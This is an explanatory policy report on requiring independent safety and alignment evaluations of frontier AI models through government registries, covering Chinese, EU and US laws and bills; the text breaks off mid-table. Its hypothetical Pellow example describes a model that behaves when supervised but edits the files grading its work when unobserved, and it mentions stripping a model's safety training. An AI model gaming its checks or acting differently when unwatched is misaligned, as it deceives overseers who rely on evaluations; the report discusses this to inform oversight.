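# Mandatory third-party safety and alignment evaluations in a government registry of AI models

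## What is a model registry, and what would outside evaluation add?

A model registry is an official database in which companies that build advanced AI models must record each model and a fixed set of facts about it. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time; several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. Governments already keep similar records of other products that can do harm. The US Food and Drug Administration registers drugs and medical devices, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a registry of products containing nuclear material, and the EU requires anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical there in a year to register it. A few jurisdictions, including China and the EU, also run registers of AI systems, though for narrower purposes.

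The most basic use of a registry is to show a government which models exist, but it also establishes who is responsible for them. The closest parallel is company registration, in which a company names an agent to accept legal papers so that a court can reach it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, add that a regulator can enforce a rule about models only if it can identify the models the rule covers. They also expect that, over time, new laws could single out models by characteristics already on record, and the officials who run the registry would learn to interpret technical claims about AI.

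### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a short essay published a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, proposes that developers of models near or slightly above GPT-4's level report to a secure government office, perhaps in the US Department of Commerce. They would disclose each model's size, how and on what data they trained it, and what they knew it could do. The disclosure would be confidential, and the company would keep the model and its training data. A developer that gave false or inadequate information would at least lose its registration, and the law would forbid anyone to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

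The essay asks for nothing more at this stage, so companies would not have to pass a test or meet a safety standard. It argues that only the companies know what they are building and which safety tests they perform, so a government that wrote detailed rules now would lack much of the information it needs. Hadfield and colleagues concede that nearly everyone who complies will mean no harm. They count this as a benefit because a company that avoids such a light requirement gives the government reason to examine it more closely.

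Hadfield also co-wrote the 2024 design, which is more detailed. A model would qualify if it passed any of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens (units of text or other data) of training material, or 10¹² parameters active in use. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations would apply to models trained mainly on data from fields such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or shown to make such work easier. The developer would register the model before releasing it to the public and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model can cause harm before it is registered, for example if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it during testing. They still prefer to tie registration to release, because information about the model is more settled by then and companies need not register experimental models they never release.

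The entry itself would cover:

- the developer's legal identity and contact details
- the model's size, general architecture and intended uses
- the computation used in training, and the amount and type of data (though not its source)
- how far the developer has opened the model to others, and how it protects the model from theft
- how the developer monitors the model after release
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer has run

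Enforcement would work mainly through the market. Businesses would have to check that the models they use are in the registry, much as US employers must check that their staff can legally work, and would be fined if they didn't. Developers would also face fines, set as a share of annual turnover. Only approved officials could read the entries, but the public could look up whether a model was registered.

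### Why add an outside evaluator?

The developer supplies everything in such an entry. McKernon and colleagues say the reported training computation should fall within 10% of an independent assessment, but they propose no such check on evaluation results. They also would not require any particular evaluation, so a company could register a model it had never tested for deception.

In 2024 they did not propose making evaluations a condition of registration because they judged the science of testing too immature to support a legal requirement and worried that the public would take a passed test as proof of safety. They wanted to add that condition once better evaluations existed. Their report lists mandatory third-party safety and alignment evaluations as one of nine things that a registry might later make possible.

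The 2024 design would have the government run the registry itself with as little outsourcing as possible, partly so that officials build technical skill and partly because outsourced oversight has failed before. Two past failures are given as examples, but only one involved outside assessors. Reliance on credit-rating agencies contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis, which does count against handing judgements to private bodies. In the other case, the US aviation regulator let firms certify parts of their own aircraft, a practice that investigators connected with Boeing's failures. There the company was checking itself, which is roughly the position of an AI developer under the 2024 design.

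Compulsory outside evaluation therefore needs a justification separate from the case for a registry. It would add to the burden that the 2024 design is meant to keep small, and it might create the dependence on private firms identified there as a risk. The case for it rests mainly on two arguments.

One argument for outside evaluation is that the company testing a model also wants to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes developers that compete on capability and speed while deciding for themselves when their systems are too risky to release, and it points to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without dishonesty, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, have found safety problems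 before release that developers then addressed. This is decent evidence for outside testing, but weaker evidence for private evaluators in particular. Several contributors to the paper work at METR and Apollo Research, organisations that test frontier models and would be obvious candidates to carry out outside evaluations.

The other argument for outside evaluation is that a regulator cannot verify a developer's claims from paperwork alone. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) observes that the people who carry out a company's safety measures know far more about them than anyone else, including the company's own board and the government. A confidential registry narrows this gap, because a developer can tell an official things it would never publish. But a reported score is of little use to an official who doesn't know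 how it was obtained. As Brundage and colleagues note, public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. A registry entry written by the developer could omit the same details. An official who reads that a model gives "no significant help" to a would-be weapon maker cannot tell how hard the testers tried to get help out of it unless someone independent examines the model and the test records.

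A third party here means a body that is neither the developer nor its customer, so a government laboratory could do the testing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they can pay higher salaries and grow faster than an agency, and because spreading authority across several bodies makes politically motivated investigations less likely. But officials who never test models may struggle to judge reports on them. A regulator could partly address this concern by using private evaluators while keeping enough technical staff to challenge their reports. The case for testing by someone other than the developer is much stronger than the case for private testers over public ones, which rests mostly on guesses about capacity.

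The label "third party" also covers very different degrees of independence. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) grades independence from low to high according to who decides which systems the assessor may examine, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are made public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its member firms use outside assessors to repeat or review the developer's own tests, to apply methods of the assessor's choosing, or to provide expertise the developer lacks. In the last case the assessor is closer to extra staff than to a check on the developer, and a registry that recorded only "assessed by a third party" would hide the difference.

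Outside evaluation is still limited. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous outside evaluations and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders have done little to assess whether developers keep to their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will identify and control severe risks. It attributes this partly to the absence of standardised external audits.

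### Four jobs that share a name

Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. This matters to legislators because a law that required "third-party evaluation" without specifying further could refer to at least four different jobs.

A capability test measures what a model can do. It is usually part of a safety evaluation, which tests what harm a model could do or help others do, and how well its safeguards prevent that harm. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to act as its developers and users intend, including when it appears to be unobserved. A compliance audit checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, the evaluator judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance from adequacy, but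 they call a compliance check a "review" when the company set the standard for itself.

Suppose a fictional developer, Pellow, registers a new model. In its framework, Pellow promises that before every release it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons and have a senior officer sign the results. An outside evaluator then does all four jobs.

The capability tests find that the model gives a novice very little help with biology. They also find that it can break into a company's computer network without human assistance, which Pellow had never looked for. In the alignment evaluation, the model follows its instructions while it seems to be supervised, but when supervision seems to lapse, it edits the files that grade its work, which it has been told to leave alone. The compliance audit finds no violations, because Pellow ran every biology test it had promised and the officer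 signed. The adequacy assessment finds that the framework does not cover cyberattacks and that Pellow has built no safeguard against them.

Pellow could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit. A stricter company, by contrast, might promise a thousand hours of attempts to defeat its safeguards, complete only six hundred, and fail its compliance audit even though its protections were far better than Pellow's. If the law rewarded only compliance, the easiest response would be to promise less.

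Pellow's situation could easily arise under real frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not just reflect an impossible standard. However, the scoring involved judgement, and it covered commitments on paper, which may be better or worse than what companies actually do.

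It found that most of the companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important commitments, including whether to pause development, and that every one of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Commitments this vague also make compliance audits harder, because an auditor cannot easily establish whether a company kept them.

The four jobs also differ in what they assess. Capability and alignment results describe a particular model, so they belong in that model's entry. Compliance and adequacy mostly concern the company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a developer's overall risk from tests of one model alone, because harm can also come from weak security or from a model that the company uses only internally. A registry organised by model would therefore need to link each entry to findings about the model's developer.

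### From registration to a decision

Mandatory outside evaluation built on a registry would have four steps. A developer registers a model. An evaluator that some authority has accredited as competent and independent examines the model. The registry records the result, and a regulator acts on it.

In Pellow's case, officials would learn from registration alone that the model exists, that Pellow is responsible for it, and that Pellow's own biology tests found nothing alarming. The evaluator would find the network break-ins and the edited files. With those findings in the registry beside Pellow's account, an official could see what Pellow had left out, and the regulator would have grounds to demand a fix or delay the release.

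The 2024 design includes the first of these steps and part of the third, since it records test results but only the developer's own. It fines companies that break the registry's requirements but sets no consequences for what the results show. A developer could honestly report alarming results and put the model on sale the same day without breaking those requirements.

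## What do laws and bills already require?

China, the EU and a few US states already require some AI companies to file information with a public authority. The filings cover services in China, models in the EU, and mostly the companies themselves in New York and Illinois. Few of these filings involve an outside evaluator. The strongest duties to use one come from a voluntary code in Europe, a new law in Illinois and a bill that Congress has not passed.

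### China and the EU

China's filing system is the oldest of these. Under the country's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) extend this duty to chatbots and similar products offered to the public, and also require a security assessment.

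In China, the company may do the compulsory assessment itself or hire a third party. TC260-003, the technical document that set out the method in 2024, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled. Most of the risks concern what the model writes, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination or infringement of other people's rights, so a model that could break into computer networks might pass. China ties the assessment to a public register by publishing lists of the services the regulator has accepted.

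The EU comes closer to a registry of models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, and the Commission must publish a list of such models. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model, but the provider may do this itself.

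The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to doing their own testing. Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models and keep information secure. Every signatory must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last covers much of what an alignment evaluation looks for. The company then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, including the outside evaluators' reports.

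A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar enough to another model already judged safe. It can also skip the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exemption is sensible while evaluators are scarce, though it leaves the company in charge of the search. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

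Even so, the code would have caught the problem at Pellow, the fictional developer whose framework promised only biology tests. If Pellow had signed it, an outside evaluator would have had to examine the model for cyberattack risks too, and a public authority would have received the findings.

In September 2024, an Australian government paper proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI and general-purpose models. One would have required an assessment of compliance with the other nine, by the developer, a third party or a public body. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead and promised an AI safety institute.

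### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not create a register of developers or models, or require audits. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model that states, among other things, how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it, but the law does not require them to use any.

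New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that the state has opened a portal where large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by that date. A new state office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust), will run the register. The state can take action against a company that fails to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how. The filings cover the developer's ownership and business details, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An official could use them to learn who controls a company, but not what its models can do.

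The state launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, alongside the portal. The centre will evaluate the safety, security and operation of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. It has $55 million in donations and capital, so it does not have to rely on fees from the companies it evaluates. It is an unusual evaluator because it is public and local but has a formal link to the regulator. The Paypers mentions no duty on developers to give the centre their models before release. Without such a duty, the centre could test only what is on the market or what a company agrees to show it.

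Illinois has the strongest requirement for outside checks. SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, in addition to frameworks, incident reports and filings much like New York's. These are compliance audits, so Pellow would pass. The state has no system for licensing the auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so the quality of an audit will depend heavily on whom the developer hires.

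Other states have looked at licensing. Virginia enacted a law this year ordering a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government recognises to assess AI developers. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a licensing system for them. California legislators have proposed their own schemes in SB 813 and AB 1405.

### Voluntary testing by the federal government

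The US government tests frontier models, but only with the developer's consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called CAISI access to major new models before and after release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for certain developers to share models with the government before public release, so it can assess national security and cybersecurity risks.

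These arrangements include hands-on testing of an unreleased model by someone other than its maker, which none of the three state laws requires. Their weakness is that companies can opt out, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A court could not enforce it, so for outside evaluation it is useful mostly as evidence that six large companies will accept an external auditor in principle.

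A government that relies on voluntary cooperation may also use the wrong legal powers when companies stop cooperating. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to using powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process, and it wants legislation to fix this as soon as possible. On that view, a statute would protect developers as well as the public.

### The FRONTIER Act

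The most complete attempt at such a statute is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require outside verification of large developers and create a register of them. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the pair released in June and later split into separate bills. That draft also required outside verification but, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, had no register of developers.

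Its register covers companies. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would give:

- the company's identity, trading names and US offices
- its significant owners, which for a privately held company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former holders from the past five years
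- three points of contact, one of them responsible for answering inquiries under the Act

The developer would renew the statement every year, or sooner if the facts changed or the developer transferred ownership of a frontier model. The Under Secretary would publish the list of registered developers.

Developers would publish information about models in transparency reports, not in that statement. They would post a report on their own websites whenever they released a new or substantially modified frontier model. Each report would include the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of any third-party involvement. The bill calls for a machine-readable format, so an official could assemble a reasonably good registry of models by collecting the reports, but it does not assign anyone to do this.

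The bill would require two kinds of outside evaluation, depending on the developer's size. Every large developer would hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its published framework, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also hire a licensed IVO to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were adequate. The IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not see a draft and negotiate over it before the government learned the verdict. A finding of imminent catastrophic risk would go to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours and could lead to an emergency order restricting the model.

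The June draft gave both jobs to a single licensed IVO and applied them to all large developers. Under the July version, a company below the top tier faces only the compliance check. If Pellow were that size, it would pass, just as in Illinois. The bill offers one remedy outside the audit by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those required every framework to cover cyberattacks, Pellow would have to promise the missing test.

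For the largest companies, much would depend on how an IVO applied the bill's definition of "adequate." Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An evaluator who is good at measuring whether a model helps with weapons has no special skill in forecasting its benefits to medicine or trade, and the developer will have optimistic figures ready. Taken literally, the test would also allow a higher risk of disaster from a very useful model than from a less useful one.

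The bill counts a model's evading the control of its developer or user as a source of catastrophic risk if the possible harm is large enough. An IVO would therefore have to consider that danger, although the bill does not list alignment evaluation as a separate requirement. The IVO's approved plan, and minimum requirements that the Under Secretary has yet to write, would determine whether the IVO had to test the model or only read the company's own results.

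### Where the bill stands

Progress has been slow. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told a broadband conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the pieces of the original package might be recombined for a floor vote in December. At the same event, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named third-party auditing among the ideas that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported.

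The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Trahan began to revise the text. Politico reported that she might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when a developer relies on AI to do most of the work of building its next models, known as recursive self-improvement.

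Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (29 November 2026) mentions no hearing on the bill and notes that Trahan had released only an outline of the new text. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Registration and compliance audits would begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and adequacy assessments a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to do them.

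### Should federal law override the states?

The sponsors disagree about a change involving preemption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws on the same subject. Preemption was part of the original bargain. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws before he persuaded Trahan.

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that deploy or use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. Despite the word "new", the clause may also affect laws already on the books, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples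 of the laws it targets.

Under the preemption clause, Illinois's audits would probably give way to the federal ones, and New York could not later require developers to submit each model to Binghamton for testing. Trahan's outline of 19 November replaces the clause with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal Act and override those that protect them less. States could then require model testing if the federal system did not.

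Industry groups argue for a single rulebook on grounds of cost and consistency. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel on 1 December that differing state definitions create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure relies on the group's own assumptions.

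We learn little about frontier audits from either point. The estimate concerns state AI laws of every kind, and state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone. Small businesses do not train frontier models. Rep. Obernolte's office quotes a supporter of the bill, Scott Franklin, praising it for covering only a "handful of companies" and sparing start-ups. The state laws also conflict only mildly at present. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours meets all three deadlines.

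A better argument for uniformity is that if ten states each wanted a slightly different audit, the few organisations able to do the work would spend their time repeating one another's audits. A federal standard could prevent that. So could an agreement among states to accept each other's audits, which would not require Congress to forbid states from setting their own requirements.

The case against a federal ceiling is mainly about speed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah on the same panel, said that states had acted because Congress had not, and that federal lawmakers could build on the states' experiments. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the June draft's proposal to stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The summary of the July bill gives no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to that bill, although its clause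 on state laws covers fewer subjects.

Fiefia was also one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against the June freeze. They feared that companies would use it to get other state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The worry has some basis, since many state laws regulate both how companies build models and how they offer them to the public, and a judge would have to decide which of the two each rule covers.

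Recent events support the states' argument. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December the president issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, maintains that a president has no authority to eliminate them. Three states passed frontier safety laws during this period, while Congress passed none. At the December panel Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive federal law could pass within a year, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one.

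A federal floor would meet most of these objections, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. Suppose a state required outside testing of every model but allowed 15 days to report incidents, while the federal Act allowed three. The state law would be stricter on testing but weaker on reporting. Comparing the laws provision by provision would solve that case, but it would not settle whether a state's model tests protect people more than a federal review of the whole company. Without clear rules for the comparison, developers could spend years in court over audits that a state had already ordered.

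### Which parts of the chain exist

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What goes on record | Is outside evaluation compulsory? | Who evaluates, and who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | In force | Algorithms and generative AI services | No; an assessment is, but the company may do it | Company or hired assessor; the internet regulator |
| EU | In force; the code is voluntary | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Not under the AI Act; code signatories accept it, with exceptions | Independent evaluators the company appoints; the AI Office |
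| California, SB 53 | In force | No register; companies publish frameworks and model reports | No | Any evaluator the company chooses; the public learns how far it took part |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027; portal open | Large developers | No | Binghamton centre, working with the state's DIGIT office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers | Yes, an annual compliance audit | A third-party auditor without a state licence |
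| US federal testing | Voluntary | No register | No | CAISI and other federal bodies, which keep the findings or share them with the developer |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Large developers | Yes: a compliance audit, plus an adequacy assessment for the largest | Auditor and licensed IVO; Commerce Department, Attorney General and participating states, with redacted reports for the public |

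Registration is the best established of the four steps a full system would need, although the EU is the only regime in the table that registers general-purpose models as such. Illinois is the first to require outside audits, which cover the company's promises. Licensing of evaluators has only been proposed. Outsiders test individual models for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, but this testing takes place under a European code and American arrangements that are both voluntary for companies.

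The largest gap is the lack of a link between evaluations and the register. The AI Office may hold an outside evaluator's report on a model on the Commission's list, but the AI Act does not make a favourable report a condition of being listed or sold. The FRONTIER Act would put a company's registration, model reports and audits in separate places. None of the laws or bills in the table requires an accredited outside evaluator to test each registered model for both safety and alignment and record the findings in the model's register entry.

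## Which models would be evaluated, and when?

Existing laws and proposals differ on whether an evaluator's result would be attached to a company or a model. New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act register companies, while the 2024 registry design registers models.

A register of developers is short and easy to update. It suits findings about a whole company, such as whether it follows its safety framework, but it is poorly suited to test results for individual models. Suppose Pellow sells five models and an evaluator finds that one can break into computer networks. If the register has a single entry for Pellow, an official who looks it up cannot tell which model is dangerous. The finding may also stay on the register long after Pellow has withdrawn that model.

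A register of models avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as one model. McKernon and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, and that by 2024 at least fifty could go under that name. They propose letting developers register families. The entry would describe in full the version that ranks highest on each of four measures: size, training computation, amount of data, and specific dangerous abilities. A new version would need a full submission only if it exceeded the family's highest level on one of these measures by about 20%. Otherwise the developer would just report its name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family.

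Because developers would be tempted to put everything into one family to save paperwork, any requirement triggered by one version would apply to all the others. The 20% rule would have a loophole if each new version became the baseline for the next, because two increases of 19% would enlarge a model by 42% without a full submission. The rule could also exempt a version that is no larger than the last but much more likely to help with weapons. Families are a sensible way to organise the paperwork, but each evaluation result should specify the version tested.

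### When does a change make a result out of date?

Suppose an evaluator tests Pellow's model in March. In April Pellow trains it further on programming, and in May it gives the model a web browser and permission to run code. In June it rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In July it loosens the filter that blocks questions about weapons. The model still has the same name, but the version tested in March is no longer in use.

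*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it. Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Better prompts and new tools don't change the weights, even if they improve performance. On this view, only Pellow's April change could produce a new model.

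That may be the right way to decide which legal duties apply to a model, but it is too narrow for a safety evaluation. Letting a model run code could help an attacker more than a month of extra training would. An evaluator should therefore test the model with the tools and safeguards that users will get, and the result should expire if the tools or safeguards change enough.

One way to measure how much a model has changed is to score both versions on several broad abilities and add up the differences. Suppose one update raises each of four scores by 5 points, and another raises a single score by 18. The first counts as the larger change, by 20 points to 18. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method because successive changes in the same direction add up, which taking only the largest difference would not track. A safety regulator, however, would probably worry more about the second update,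 especially if the 18 points are in cyberattack ability.

Another method compares the two versions' answers question by question. It can focus on a single field, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The study also acknowledges that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. Pellow's model might become more inclined to edit the files used to grade its work without getting any better at programming. Even modest further training could therefore make an alignment result out of date, and an ability score would not reveal the change.

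### Defining a substantial modification

Both methods require fresh tests, so a law needs a simpler way to decide when to order them. The usual trigger is a "substantial modification", a change large enough to create new duties.

The EU AI Act already uses the term "substantial modification" for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the purpose of general-purpose models is harder to define. Planning for changes in advance is also difficult, and Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can put reliable limits on how further training will alter a model's behaviour.

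The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives counts a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a substantial modification if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and the release of the model's weights. This definition covers Pellow's browser, which a definition based on training would miss. But it is circular, because the developer must know that a change requires an assessment before it can know that the change is substantial. It also doesn't mention further training, although the bill's definition of a frontier model treats fine-tuning as a kind of substantial modification. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

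In Europe, someone who alters another company's model takes on a provider's duties when the alteration passes a threshold of one-third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Later training by the original provider never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. A European registry could therefore keep one entry for a model through years of retraining, so it would need a separate rule for when an evaluation expires.

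*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a lower line of 15%, but for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a law's computation threshold. The figure is based on the smallest increase in training computation that produces a detectable improvement. In published experiments, a model's prediction error fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15, and random variation was about 1%. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore treated a 2% fall as detectable, which requires 14.4% more computation (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144).

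The derivation concerns general ability, but the same paper cites a technique that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computation. Removing safeguards can also take little computation. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists this as a gap in thresholds based on computation, and notes that a developer could stop just below the threshold. It also considers triggers based on the type of change, such as whether someone has altered the model's safety features.

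A workable law would probably list the changes that always require a new evaluation, including weakening safeguards, adding tools that let the model act on other systems, and releasing its weights. A computation threshold could then cover large training runs that are not on the list.

### Models that anyone can alter

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. If an evaluator later finds a dangerous ability, the developer cannot withdraw every copy. McKernon and colleagues describe BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 from which researchers easily removed the safety training. They expect regulators will have to check open models before release and to a higher standard than closed ones.

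Registering each altered version would achieve little. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama listed in December 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The European rule exempts modifiers who use less than a third of the original model's training computation, and nearly all use far less. Those who exceed that threshold have to document only their own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk. In that case, they must meet every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

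A person who cheaply removes a model's safeguards would thus have no duty to get it evaluated, even though its original evaluation no longer applies. The best time to deal with this is before the weights become public. The evaluator should test the model with its safeguards trained away, since someone is likely to do that within days of release. These tests would still miss abilities that later training adds. But open weights also make it easier for outsiders to find problems after release, as McKernon and colleagues acknowledge.

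### Which models and companies should the law cover?

Most of these laws and bills begin with training computation, which developers can measure and often know before training ends. Whether a model is covered can depend on which training counts. For example, a developer might train a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶, and then use another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards the model for good results. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is covered if the rules count later training as well as the original run, but not if they count only the original run.

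SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both cover this model because they count later training. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would not have covered it, because the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the later training, since 2 × 10²⁵ is 22% of the original computation. But if the developer had used 9.5 × 10²⁵ at first and 1 × 10²⁵ later, their rule would not count the later training, because it would be only 10.5% of the original, even though the total would still exceed 10²⁶.

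The rules exempt fine-tuning below a minimum size because most fine-tuning is small and too widespread for regulators to track. This is a good reason to exempt people who modify other companies' models. It is less persuasive for the original developer, which can keep a running total of its own fine-tuning and is best able to plan its training to exploit a loophole.

Even a complete count of training computation can miss capable models. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched others with 60% less computation. The FRONTIER Act's count does not explicitly include the larger model's training. Developers can also let a model use far more computation when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace about 99% of the training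 computation, although they caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure this.

Training methods also improve. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.25 × 10²⁵. The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, taking such gains into account, but would allow the Under Secretary only to raise them. This is a serious flaw in a bill about dangerous abilities, because a model could have those abilities and still fall below the thresholds. SB 53 requires a yearly report from 2027 that would inform changes to its thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

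Revenue and spending tests are meant to spare companies that could not afford the duties. Most of SB 53 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development and sets three tiers, each including the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
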